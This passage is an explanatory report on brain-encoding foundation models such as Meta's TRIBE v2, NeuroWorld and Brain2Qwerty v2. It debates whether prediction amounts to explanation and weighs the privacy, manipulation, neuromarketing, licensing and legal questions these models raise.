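A model of mouse vision gives a better idea of what this approach can achieve with more detailed recordings. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, published in *Nature* in April 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of several mice respond to natural videos. They recorded the neurons (about 135,000, according to The Transmitter) with calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent marker to follow individual neurons.

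The model also predicted responses to stimuli unlike its training videos, such as noise patterns and elements all moving in one direction. The Debrief reports that the model adapted to new mice with little extra data, sometimes only four minutes of recordings, and that its predictions were 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than those of earlier leading models.

Wang and colleagues then tested the model against anatomy. Some of their data came from MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons' activity and mapped their shapes and connections. The model predicted neurons' types, features of their dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and which neurons were connected. This is a harder test than predicting more activity, because the model had learned from responses to videos, and anatomy is a different kind of data.

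d'Ascoli and colleagues report no comparable test of TRIBE v2. They reproduced known brain-scanning results in silico and found familiar networks in the output layer, but both checks compare the model with more patterns of activity.

In *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University argue that even the mouse result falls short of an explanation. They accept that the model's weights are partly consistent with anatomy, but say this doesn't reveal how the circuits compute. For instance, knowing that two neurons are connected doesn't tell a researcher what the connection contributes to recognising a moving object.

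### Accurate predictions from a wrong theory

Serre and Pavlick worry that researchers will mistake a good fit for an explanation of how the brain works. They do not object to prediction where prediction is the goal, and they expect foundation models to help with tasks such as adjusting deep brain stimulation for people with Parkinson's disease.

They give the example of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who predicted the positions of the planets by having them move on circles whose centres moved on other circles. His predictions were accurate, but his theory was wrong. In modern notation, a sum of $K$ such circles is

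$$p(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,e^{i\omega_k t}$$

where $c_k$ sets the size and starting point of circle $k$, and $\omega_k$ its speed. With enough circles, this formula can approximate any smooth closed path, including one that no planet could follow. Newton's law of gravity rules out most of those paths, and so it explains why planets move as they do. A large transformer resembles the circles in this respect, since it could probably have learned to predict a brain organised quite differently from ours.

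A recent experiment suggests that neural networks, like Ptolemy's model of the planets, can predict accurately without capturing the underlying laws. Serre and Pavlick describe models that researchers trained on simulated orbits generated from Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they hadn't learned those laws. Unlike Newton's laws in this experiment, the rules that govern the brain aren't simple and don't fully determine the data that models are trained on.

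Models can also rely on shortcuts. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, is sometimes accurate even without information about the task because it uses regularities in the sequence of earlier choices. A person could not perform the task this way. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 used scanner drift in a similar way, but a shortcut that depends on the content of films would be harder to notice.

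Pavlick put the objection more bluntly in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Scientists understand the mathematics of these networks but have no theory of how the networks produce intelligent behaviour. If a network predicts the brain, both the network and the brain still need to be explained.

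The best reply is that a network is much easier to examine than a brain. Researchers can record every unit in a network, run the same input a thousand times, and remove one part to see what changes. They can do very little of this in a living person. For similar reasons, Toneva wants to treat AI models as model organisms that researchers can perturb.

Serre and Pavlick largely agree, and they recommend mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. In some language models, for example, adding a fixed list of numbers to the representation of "good" makes the model produce the Spanish "bueno", and the same addition works for other words. If the brain of a bilingual person organised meaning in this way, then the patterns of activity $b$ for different words should satisfy

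$$b(\text{bueno}) - b(\text{good}) \approx b(\text{frío}) - b(\text{cold})$$

Researchers could test a hypothesis like this with a brain scanner. Serre and Pavlick think such hypotheses are useful even if the brain turns out to work differently, because the test would still teach researchers something about both the network and the brain. The network's value then comes from what researchers learn by studying it, and its prediction score is mainly a sign that it is worth studying.

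TRIBE v2 is only partly suited to this approach. Anyone can examine its transformer, but a circuit inside it might not correspond to anything in the brain. It might only translate another model's embeddings into a form that fits the scans.

### Whether understanding needs a body

Brunton's argument would still apply to a network that researchers understood completely. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter that sets out her case at length, gives the example of a dead trout that appears to swim upstream towards a rock. Water swirling off the rock bends the trout's body in a way that pushes it forward. A neuroscientist who saw only the movement might look for the brain circuit that controls it, but no circuit is involved.

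The essay argues that a network could learn to control swimming in a completely different way from a fish's brain, because the body does part of the work. Brunton therefore wants foundation models to include muscles and the forces they produce, not only the positions of joints in a video. She thinks the fruit fly is the closest to having a full model of this kind, since researchers have mapped the wiring of its brain and nerve cord and can connect a simulation of both to a simulated body.

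She also points to feedback in the brain. Most inputs to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, come from places other than the eye, and many come back from the cortex. A model in which information flows only inward from the senses leaves out this feedback.

Even someone lying still and watching a film acts by moving their eyes, though it is less obvious that a model of this person's brain needs to simulate muscles. TRIBE v2 receives the whole frame, while the viewer sees one part of it sharply and chooses where to look next. Two people who look at different faces in the same shot receive different input, and the model cannot represent the difference. Adding eye-tracking data would be a much smaller change than simulating a body, and it would show how much of the unexplained activity depends on where people look.

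Advocates of scale could answer Brunton that a large enough model might learn the body's effects from data, without an explicit simulation. According to The Transmitter's essay on neural foundation models, this is possible in principle but probably impractical, because the effects vary with attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience. By contrast, *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*, also in The Transmitter, argues for combining larger models, more computing and much more data to find the principles of brain function. The "bitter lesson" is the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing tend to beat methods built on human insight. The evidence for it in AI concerns performance, though, and a method can perform better without making anything easier to understand.

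Serre and Pavlick give another reason for doubt. Brains acquired their abilities through evolution and development, with each step building on what was already there. A network that becomes more accurate with more data has no such history, so it may predict brain activity through a process that no brain has ever used.

### What TRIBE v2 leaves out

D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some senses, but they call its treatment of the brain as a passive observer a more fundamental limitation. A model that doesn't represent choices or movements can't explain why someone looks away from a frightening scene, even if it predicts the visual response to that scene perfectly.

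Other limitations they concede also restrict what the model can explain. The blood signal is too slow to show the order in which the brain processes a scene. The model's only inputs are sight, sound and language, so it has to attribute all the activity it can predict to them. For example, if a scene of someone touching ice evokes activity in areas that respond to touch, the model can learn that association without any data on touch itself.

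The restriction to healthy adults excludes much of the evidence neuroscientists have traditionally used to learn what a brain area does. When damage to an area takes away an ability, the area probably contributes to that ability. Researchers also get clues from development, since they can see which responses appear before a child learns to read and which appear after.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also acknowledge that deep networks are black boxes that can hide the basis of their predictions. Even so, they describe TRIBE v2 as a platform for interpreting neural function through intervention. Its design allows only one kind of intervention. The predicted activity at vertex $v$ is

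$$\hat{y}_v(t) = w_v^{\top} h_t(x) + c_v$$

where $x$ is the film, $h_t$ is the transformer's output at time $t$, and $w_v$ and $c_v$ are the vertex's own weights and constant. No vertex appears in the equation for any other. If a researcher sets the whole primary visual cortex to zero, the predictions for the rest of the brain stay exactly the same. In a person, the same damage would deprive later visual areas of most of their input and cause blindness.

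In the in-silico experiments, researchers change the film and see what the model predicts. They can't use the model to find out how one brain area affects another. A network that predicted the effects of a stroke or electrical stimulation would have a much stronger claim to explain the brain, because it would have to represent how brain areas influence each other.

### Modelling the brain's own state

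A newer group of models includes the brain's existing activity as well as the stimulus. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroWorld*, introduced one of the first in August. NeuroWorld compresses a real brain scan into a list of numbers, $z_t$, that represents the brain's current state. It then predicts the next state from the earlier ones and from the film so far:

$$\tilde{z}_{t+1} = P(z_1,\dots,z_t;\; a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

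Here $a_t$ represents the pictures, sound and dialogue at time $t$, and $P$ is the network that Dong and colleagues trained. The model starts from a single scan and feeds its own predictions back in, usually for 20 steps. A final layer for each person turns the states back into brain activity. Unlike TRIBE v2, NeuroWorld can't use later parts of the film.

Dong and colleagues tested it on 30 people in three datasets, including a new one from Singapore called SG-MIND. They rebuilt TRIBE and MIRAGE so that these models couldn't use later parts of the film either. The table gives the encoding scores.

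| Dataset | People | NeuroWorld | TRIBE-based | MIRAGE-based | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod (*Friends*, season 6) | 4 | 0.273 | 0.249 | 0.254 | 0.223 |
| CineBrain | 6 | 0.282 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.217 |
| SG-MIND | 20 | 0.211 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.036 |

NeuroWorld's lead on *Friends* is modest, and it had the advantage of starting from a real scan. The gaps on the other two datasets are much larger, but they may have little to do with TRIBE's design. On CineBrain, the TRIBE-based model scored less than half as high as a linear regression, so it may have been a poor fit for a small dataset.

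Most of NeuroWorld's accuracy on the Courtois data depends on the film. When the researchers gave it the right starting scan but the wrong part of a film, its score fell from 0.276 to 0.114. When it received the real scans up to each moment and had to predict only the next one, it scored 0.539. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the blood signal changes slowly and each scan resembles the one before. Dong and colleagues don't compare it with a forecast that repeats the last scan.

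The NeuroWorld paper acknowledges that its model was tested only on films, with the brain divided into about 1,000 parcels, and only on people whose scans it had trained on. The paper suggests using the model to predict how a different sequence of scenes would have changed later brain activity, but it doesn't check such a prediction in a scanner.

A model can include a brain state without tracking anything useful about the person. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of Mind*, designed a test for this using people who watched the same film twice. If $x^{(1)}_t$ and $x^{(2)}_t$ are the scans from the two viewings, the model has to predict their difference, $d_t = x^{(1)}_t - x^{(2)}_t$, from the brain activity that came before:

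$$\text{State} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert d_t - \hat{d}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert d_t\rVert^2}$$

TRIBE v2 scores exactly zero because it makes the same prediction for both viewings. Earlier models that included the brain's state reached at most 0.4 per cent. Wei and colleagues' own model, Spectator, reached 5.5 per cent.

Much of the difference between two viewings is noise that no model could predict, so the 5.5 per cent may be a larger share of the real difference. However, some of that 5.5 per cent may reflect scanner drift rather than a state of mind. The contest recordings used in the test still contain slow drift, and a model given three minutes of earlier scans could learn to continue it.

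Spectator is also a useful example for the debate about explanation, because it is linear. If $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ describes the effect of the film and $c$ is a constant, its forecast $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{s}_{t+k} = A^k s_t + \sum_{j=1}^{k} A^{k-j}\,(B\,a_{t+j} + c)$$

The first term comes from the person's earlier brain activity and the rest from the film and the constant, so researchers can separate them exactly. Wei and colleagues found that earlier activity mattered most at the start of a forecast, especially in prefrontal and parietal cortex, while the film dominated later in sensory areas and areas that follow a story. Spectator also outperformed versions with transformers, so in this case making the model interpretable didn't reduce its accuracy. Spectator still only describes how activity changes over time, not which circuits cause the changes.

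### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Evidence could settle part of the disagreement between Brunton and Mineault. If models without bodies keep improving and start to predict the effects of stimulation or injury, Brunton's claim about their limits will look too strong. Mineault's confidence in scale will look misplaced if those models fail wherever people move and make choices, and models with bodies succeed. Experiments can also test whether a circuit found in a network exists in the brain, and whether more data from more people makes networks more like the brain.

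Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald that AI and people are very unlikely to work in exactly the same way, but also unlikely to have nothing in common. Her doctoral student Michael Lepori said it is an open question whether the models will reveal anything about what they model.

People who accept the same results could still disagree about whether an explanation has to be simple enough for a person to grasp. The Transmitter's essay on neural foundation models uses Newton's laws as the standard, because a physicist can use them to tell a child why pulling in their arms makes them spin faster on a chair. The essay also cites Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicts, which is perfectly accurate and useless. A complete simulation of the brain might be like that map. It would satisfy someone who thinks an explanation is whatever lets us predict and control a system,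 but not Serre and Pavlick, who hold that even a perfect imitation of brain activity does not explain the mechanism.

Konrad Kording had warned against mistaking TRIBE v2's predictions for understanding, but he doubts that neuroscientists should spend much time on such philosophical questions. *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* (Kording, 2026) argues that a recent analysis of the field's philosophy "gets it backwards". Quietists decline to take sides in certain disputes because they think no theory is needed to resolve them. Much laboratory work would lose little by adopting that attitude, because researchers can test whether a model predicts the effect of stimulating a brain area without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

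The definition matters more when researchers decide what to build. A device that steers brain activity away from a disease state could work even if nobody understood the model inside it, so researchers developing treatments might reasonably choose the most accurate model available. Those studying how the brain follows a story might do better with a less accurate model whose parts they can test separately.

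## Does it threaten privacy or make manipulation easier?

The public version of TRIBE v2 can't reveal what anyone is thinking, because it predicts an average response without measuring the viewer. Manipulation is harder to rule out, since a good prediction of the average response might be enough to choose what millions of people see. Nobody has shown that the model can do this well, and there is no public evidence that Meta uses it to select posts or advertisements.

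### What a prediction reveals about a person

Suppose a company knows that someone watched a video about debt. That record may suggest that she has money worries, but running the video through TRIBE v2 would reveal nothing more about her, because the prediction is the same for every viewer. MindReader's *Mind Reading 101*, a guide to one of the content-scoring tools built on TRIBE v2, tells users that they "won't get a personal readout".

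If the model is fine-tuned on someone's scans, however, a company that holds it could estimate her response to a political speech or a sexual image without scanning her again. It isn't clear how personal the estimate would be, because d'Ascoli and colleagues haven't shown that fine-tuning learns how she responds rather than features of the study she took part in.

The fine-tuned model might also identify her in an anonymous dataset. Suppose the dataset holds recordings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from $n$ people who watched film $x$, and $f_s$ is the model fitted to person $s$. Someone could look for the recording that best matches the model's prediction:

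$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k\ \text{corr}\big(f_s(x),\, y_k\big)$$

If fine-tuning had captured enough of what is distinctive about her, recording $\hat{k}$ would probably be hers. The TRIBE v2 paper doesn't test this.

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related risk called a membership inference attack, in which someone works out that a particular person's data is in a supposedly anonymous dataset. This risk could grow if a company that sells brain-sensing headbands trained a model on its customers' recordings together with public archives from epilepsy patients. TRIBE v2 adds little such risk for its 25 training volunteers, because other researchers can already obtain their scans and Meta didn't release the output layers fitted to them.

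All these uses require a brain recording. Naveen A, writing in The Goan, calls covert use of fMRI physically implausible because the scanner costs millions of dollars. Naveen A is concerned instead that progress on models like TRIBE v2 will speed up decoding from portable sensors, where consent is harder to guarantee, and proposes audits for anyone who fine-tunes a model on identifiable neural data. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) extends the concern to whole groups. If consumer, medical and workplace devices build up large collections of neural data, whoever controls the data could use it for profiling or mass manipulation.

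### Decoding typed sentences with Brain2Qwerty v2

Brain2Qwerty v2, which Meta announced on 29 June 2026, is much closer to what people mean by mind reading. It uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the faint magnetic fields of active neurons fast enough to follow individual keystrokes. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for 10 hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total.

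According to Meta, the system got an average of 61 per cent of the words right, against 8 per cent for other non-invasive methods. For the best participant, it got 78 per cent right, and about half of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word. A language model uses context to fill in what the recording leaves unclear, so a decoded sentence can read fluently and still be wrong. That would matter if anyone treated it as evidence of what a person meant.

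*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested whether Brain2Qwerty could identify letters from the timing of keystrokes alone, by replacing the brain recordings with synthetic signals that kept the same timing. Accuracy for individual characters fell from 34.9 to 6.8 per cent (guessing would give 3.45), so most of the information must come from the brain recordings.

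That information concerns sentences the volunteers were deliberately typing, and it probably includes the commands to their fingers, so it doesn't show that the system could decode a private thought. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) also points out that the MEG scanner fills a room. With electroencephalography, which is cheaper and more portable, the system got 65 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 29 per cent with MEG.

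Meta says the system works in real time, but The Next Web reports that the models need a complete typing session before they produce anything. Either way, nobody could use it on a person without that person's cooperation. But its accuracy rose with the amount of data, so it may improve. A portable sensor that matched MEG would affect privacy far more than a better version of TRIBE v2 would.

### The argument about Meta's feeds

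Manipulation doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts. A company that wants to hold people's attention might only need to know which of two clips has the stronger effect on a typical viewer. The argument that Meta could use TRIBE v2 this way has five steps:

1. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it profits from attention.
2. Its feeds consist of video, sound and text, which are the model's three inputs.
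3. A computer can run the model on far more clips than a laboratory could show to volunteers.
4. The predicted brain responses indicate what viewers will do.
5. Meta could therefore choose or create content for its predicted effect on the brain, even where that effect is bad for the viewer.

The first two steps are true. Rijo (2026), in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*, puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion, up 27 per cent. According to The Keyword, a trade publication, Meta has already automated much of the advertising process. Its Advantage+ system handles targeting and placement, and its Andromeda system narrows down millions of possible advertisements in real time.

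The third step is also plausible. *Creative Neural Scoring*, a web page showing one outside developer's results, lists a cost of about $0.06 to predict responses to 7.5 seconds of a still advertisement. Scoring a million advertisements this way would cost about $60,000. Meta would need to score each one only once, because the prediction doesn't depend on who sees the ad.

Predicting an average response also weakens the fourth step, because Meta's systems try to match each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, and an average can't distinguish one person from another. The evidence that the model predicts behaviour at all is also poor, given the null result on YouTube replays and the mixed results on memorability.

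Meta also has a much more direct source of information, which is what people do. Suppose 2 per cent of viewers click on an advertisement. After $n$ people have seen it, the standard error of the observed click rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 viewers, the uncertainty in the click rate would be 0.14 percentage points, so Meta would know the rate fairly precisely. A brain prediction could help mainly before anyone had seen the advertisement. Even then, Meta could predict clicks without brain data by training a model on the video features and click records of earlier advertisements.

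The fifth step requires more than an effect on attention, since a good film also holds people's attention and nobody calls that manipulation. Influence becomes manipulative when it bypasses a person's judgement, and a map of predicted blood oxygen can't show whether that has happened.

Someone could also use the model to design content, which is more worrying. Bladon and Bent did this with still images, though they didn't test the images on people. Sahu and Pandey acknowledge that a reliable predictor of moment-to-moment engagement would clearly be useful for manipulative media. Their negative result reduces that concern for the signal they tested, but they caution that others could use their released scoring code in further attempts.

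The Keyword reports that Meta has announced no plans to put TRIBE v2 into its advertising products, and Meta's own announcement doesn't mention advertising. This doesn't rule out internal experiments. The non-commercial licence wouldn't prevent them, since it restricts other people's use of Meta's model. An outside audit of Meta's ranking systems could settle the question.

### Why many people distrust Meta

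Much of the suspicion comes from how Meta treats other kinds of data. On 1 October 2025, the company announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their advertisements and recommendations. Someone who asked about a family holiday might see hotel advertisements. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the assistant.

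Meta called the change a "natural progression" and said advertisements would not appear inside the conversations. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the chatbot might start nudging people to disclose information that makes them easier to target. According to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025), 36 advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend the programme. They objected that people often tell chatbots about their health and relationships, and that Meta had not asked users to opt in.

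The criticism continued in 2026, when *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* (Hutchinson, 2026) gave what it calls an incomplete list of accusations that Meta misused people's data. That August, Meta signed a $17.2 billion settlement concerning teenagers (Rijo, 2026, *The week AI agents got the ad account*). *Meta's teen settlement borrows tobacco's structure and tobacco's flaws* (Rijo, 2026) compares its terms to those that US states reached with tobacco companies in 1998. The settlement is a consent judgment, whose terms the parties agreed, and not a court's finding after a trial that Meta's products are addictive.

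This record gives people reason to doubt that Meta would hold back if TRIBE v2 turned out to be useful for advertising, but it isn't evidence that the model is useful for that. The chatbot data are a much greater threat to privacy than TRIBE v2, because someone who tells the chatbot about her depression is giving Meta information about herself.

### Tools that score advertisements and web pages

Outside developers have been more open about their marketing ambitions. Four days after the release, *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO* (Yesilyurt, 2026) introduced NeuralSEO, which scores titles, opening paragraphs and screenshots for people who want their pages to do well in search results. *Ad Brain Scorer* gives an advertisement seven scores, and NeuroPeer computes more than 18 marketing measures from a video. All three tools infer a mental state or a behaviour from predicted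 activity in a brain area.

| Tool | Where it looks | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSEO | Frontal attention networks | Whether readers will stay on the page |
| Ad Brain Scorer | Visual cortex | Attention |
| NeuroPeer | Nucleus accumbens, first three seconds | A "hook score" |
| Creative Neural Scoring | Amygdala, insula and parts of frontal cortex | Emotion |

Some of these scores can't come from the public model, which doesn't cover the nucleus accumbens or the amygdala. The method NeuroPeer's developers describe groups the 20,484 cortical vertices into regions, which can't yield a value for the nucleus accumbens. They may use additional weights, such as Fernandez's, but they don't mention any. Fernandez lists making "the brain watch reels" among the uses of those weights.

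NeuroPeer cites a study by Tong and colleagues to support its hook score, and says the study showed that brain activity in the first three seconds predicts whether people stop scrolling. But Tong and colleagues used real brain scans, and they forecast how often the public viewed a video, not whether anyone stopped scrolling.

NeuralSEO's inputs also poorly match how people use search results. The program converts each title to synthetic speech, although searchers read titles silently and often only glance at them. For screenshots, it crops out each part of the page and scores it separately, which Yesilyurt calls the closest thing to eye-tracking without the hardware. But people looking at a results page choose between its parts, and TRIBE v2 is known to handle the position of things in view poorly.

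The arithmetic can mislead too. Ad Brain Scorer compares each group of areas with the average for the whole cortex and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If $a_r$ is the predicted activity in group $r$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the cortex, the description implies something like

$$\text{score}_r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_r}}, \qquad z_r = \frac{a_r - \bar{a}}{\sigma}$$

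Suppose $a_r$ for the "reward" areas and $\bar{a}$ are both 0.05, so the reward score is 0.5. An editor then adds fast cuts, which strongly activate visual cortex and raise $\bar{a}$ to 0.08. If $\sigma$ stays at 0.1, the reward score drops to 0.43, even though the predicted activity in the reward areas hasn't changed.

*Creative Neural Scoring* shows how easily people can over-interpret such numbers. It rates a still advertisement for holiday homes at 45 out of 100 for emotion, its highest score, and attributes this to the "aspirational messaging". Yet predicted activity in the emotion areas started at 0.001, almost exactly average, and fell to −0.052 within six seconds.

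### Working backwards from a brain area

These tools all depend on reverse inference, which means reasoning from activity in a brain area to a mental state. Most experiments go the other way. Researchers ask volunteers to pay attention, for example, and measure which areas become more active. Reversing the result works only if those areas are rarely active for other reasons. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{engaged} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{engaged})\,P(\text{engaged})}{P(\text{active})}$$

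Suppose that half of all viewers are engaged and the other half are bored, and that visual cortex is highly active in 90 per cent of the engaged viewers and 80 per cent of the bored ones. It is then highly active in 85 per cent of all viewers, and the probability that one of them is engaged is $0.45/0.85$, or 53 per cent. This is barely more than the 50 per cent the advertiser started with, because visual cortex responds to nearly anything that moves or flickers.

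Marketing researchers know the problem well. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, review both directions of inference and argue for combining brain scans with behavioural and other data. *Your brain on neuromarketing* examines what marketers can learn from a measured response to a stimulus. Even iMotions, a company that sells research tools to marketers, explains in *The Brain's Buy Button Is a Myth* that reward areas also respond to eating and social bonding, so activity there doesn't show that someone will buy a product, or even that they liked the advertisement.

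With TRIBE v2, there is a further source of error, because the activity is itself a prediction. As a rough illustration, suppose the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the real group response, and that response has a correlation of 0.46 with viewing figures. If the predictions are related to viewing only through the real response, their correlation with viewing is

$$0.4 \times 0.46 \approx 0.18$$

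which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance. Both figures are generous. The first comes from TRIBE v2's best dataset, and the second from Tong and colleagues' result for the nucleus accumbens, which the public model doesn't cover.

A single correct prediction is weak evidence that a tool works. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* (2026) describes a Reddit user whose tool flagged a post by Elon Musk as likely to go viral. A tool that flagged half of all posts would get one such case right half the time, and Musk's posts reach a huge audience whatever they contain. A useful test would score several hundred advertisements before they are published, keep those scores fixed, and check whether they predict results better than ordinary video features do.

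Some developers acknowledge the limits. The maker of the "virality score" on Replicate says the score relates the predictions to intuitions about what does well on social media, and warns against using it for hiring or lending. NeuroPeer says its measures are interpretive and don't guarantee marketing results. Fakewhale found that adoption was still at a very early stage in May 2026, with no integration into mainstream editing or advertising software.

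### What the licence forbids

The CC BY-NC licence forbids using the model mainly for commercial advantage or payment. An agency that charged clients to test their advertisements with TRIBE v2 would therefore need separate permission. NeuroPeer's users are told that commercial use requires an agreement with Meta, and Yesilyurt restricts NeuralSEO to non-commercial use. However, people who want to sell something can still use a non-commercial tool, and Meta would probably struggle to find out what they did with the scores.

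The label on the model's official Hugging Face page briefly gave the wrong licence, CC BY, which allows commercial use. Meta's page history shows a correction on 27 March, the day after the release. The announcement had specified the non-commercial licence from the start.

The licence restricts commercial use but not manipulation, so it wouldn't necessarily stop unpaid volunteers from using the model to make political propaganda more effective. It also doesn't stop a company from training a similar model on its own recordings.

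### Which laws apply

Most of the new rules on brain data protect measurements of a particular person, so they don't cover TRIBE v2's default output. The EU's ban on manipulative AI could apply, because it concerns what a system does to people, whether or not it uses brain data.

| Rule | Recorded brain activity | Predicted average response |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 amendment | Covered if used to identify someone | Not covered |
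| California's 2024 amendment | Covered | Not covered as neural data |
| UNESCO's 2025 recommendation | Covered, but not binding | Arguably within its scope, but not personal data |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Applies if the use is manipulative and harmful | Applies on the same terms |

Colorado's neural data rules took effect in August 2024 and California's in January 2025, according to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on decoding mental images. Both states define neural data as information from measuring a person's nervous system. California's definition excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as a film.

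California's broader privacy law still covers inferences that a company uses to build a profile of a consumer. If Meta combined predicted responses with someone's viewing history and labelled her as easily frightened, that label would be personal information even though no neural data went into it.

It is less clear whether California's definition of neural data covers predictions from a model fine-tuned on someone's scans. The scans themselves are neural data, but a prediction of that person's response to a new film comes partly from the scans and partly from the film.

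UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which its member states adopted on 11 November 2025, asks governments to protect neural data and other data that can reveal a person's mental state. It defines neurotechnology broadly enough to arguably include software that predicts brain activity. But the average response to an advertisement isn't information about any particular person, so the privacy provisions have little to protect.

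Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate provision covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age.

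A feed that used TRIBE v2 to pick the more gripping of two cookery videos would almost certainly be legal, and under the Act's recitals, ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. A system that tuned gambling advertisements to overwhelm people's judgement might be illegal. Regulators would have to prove that the advertisements changed people's decisions and were likely to cause serious harm, and a predicted brain map would be weak evidence of either.
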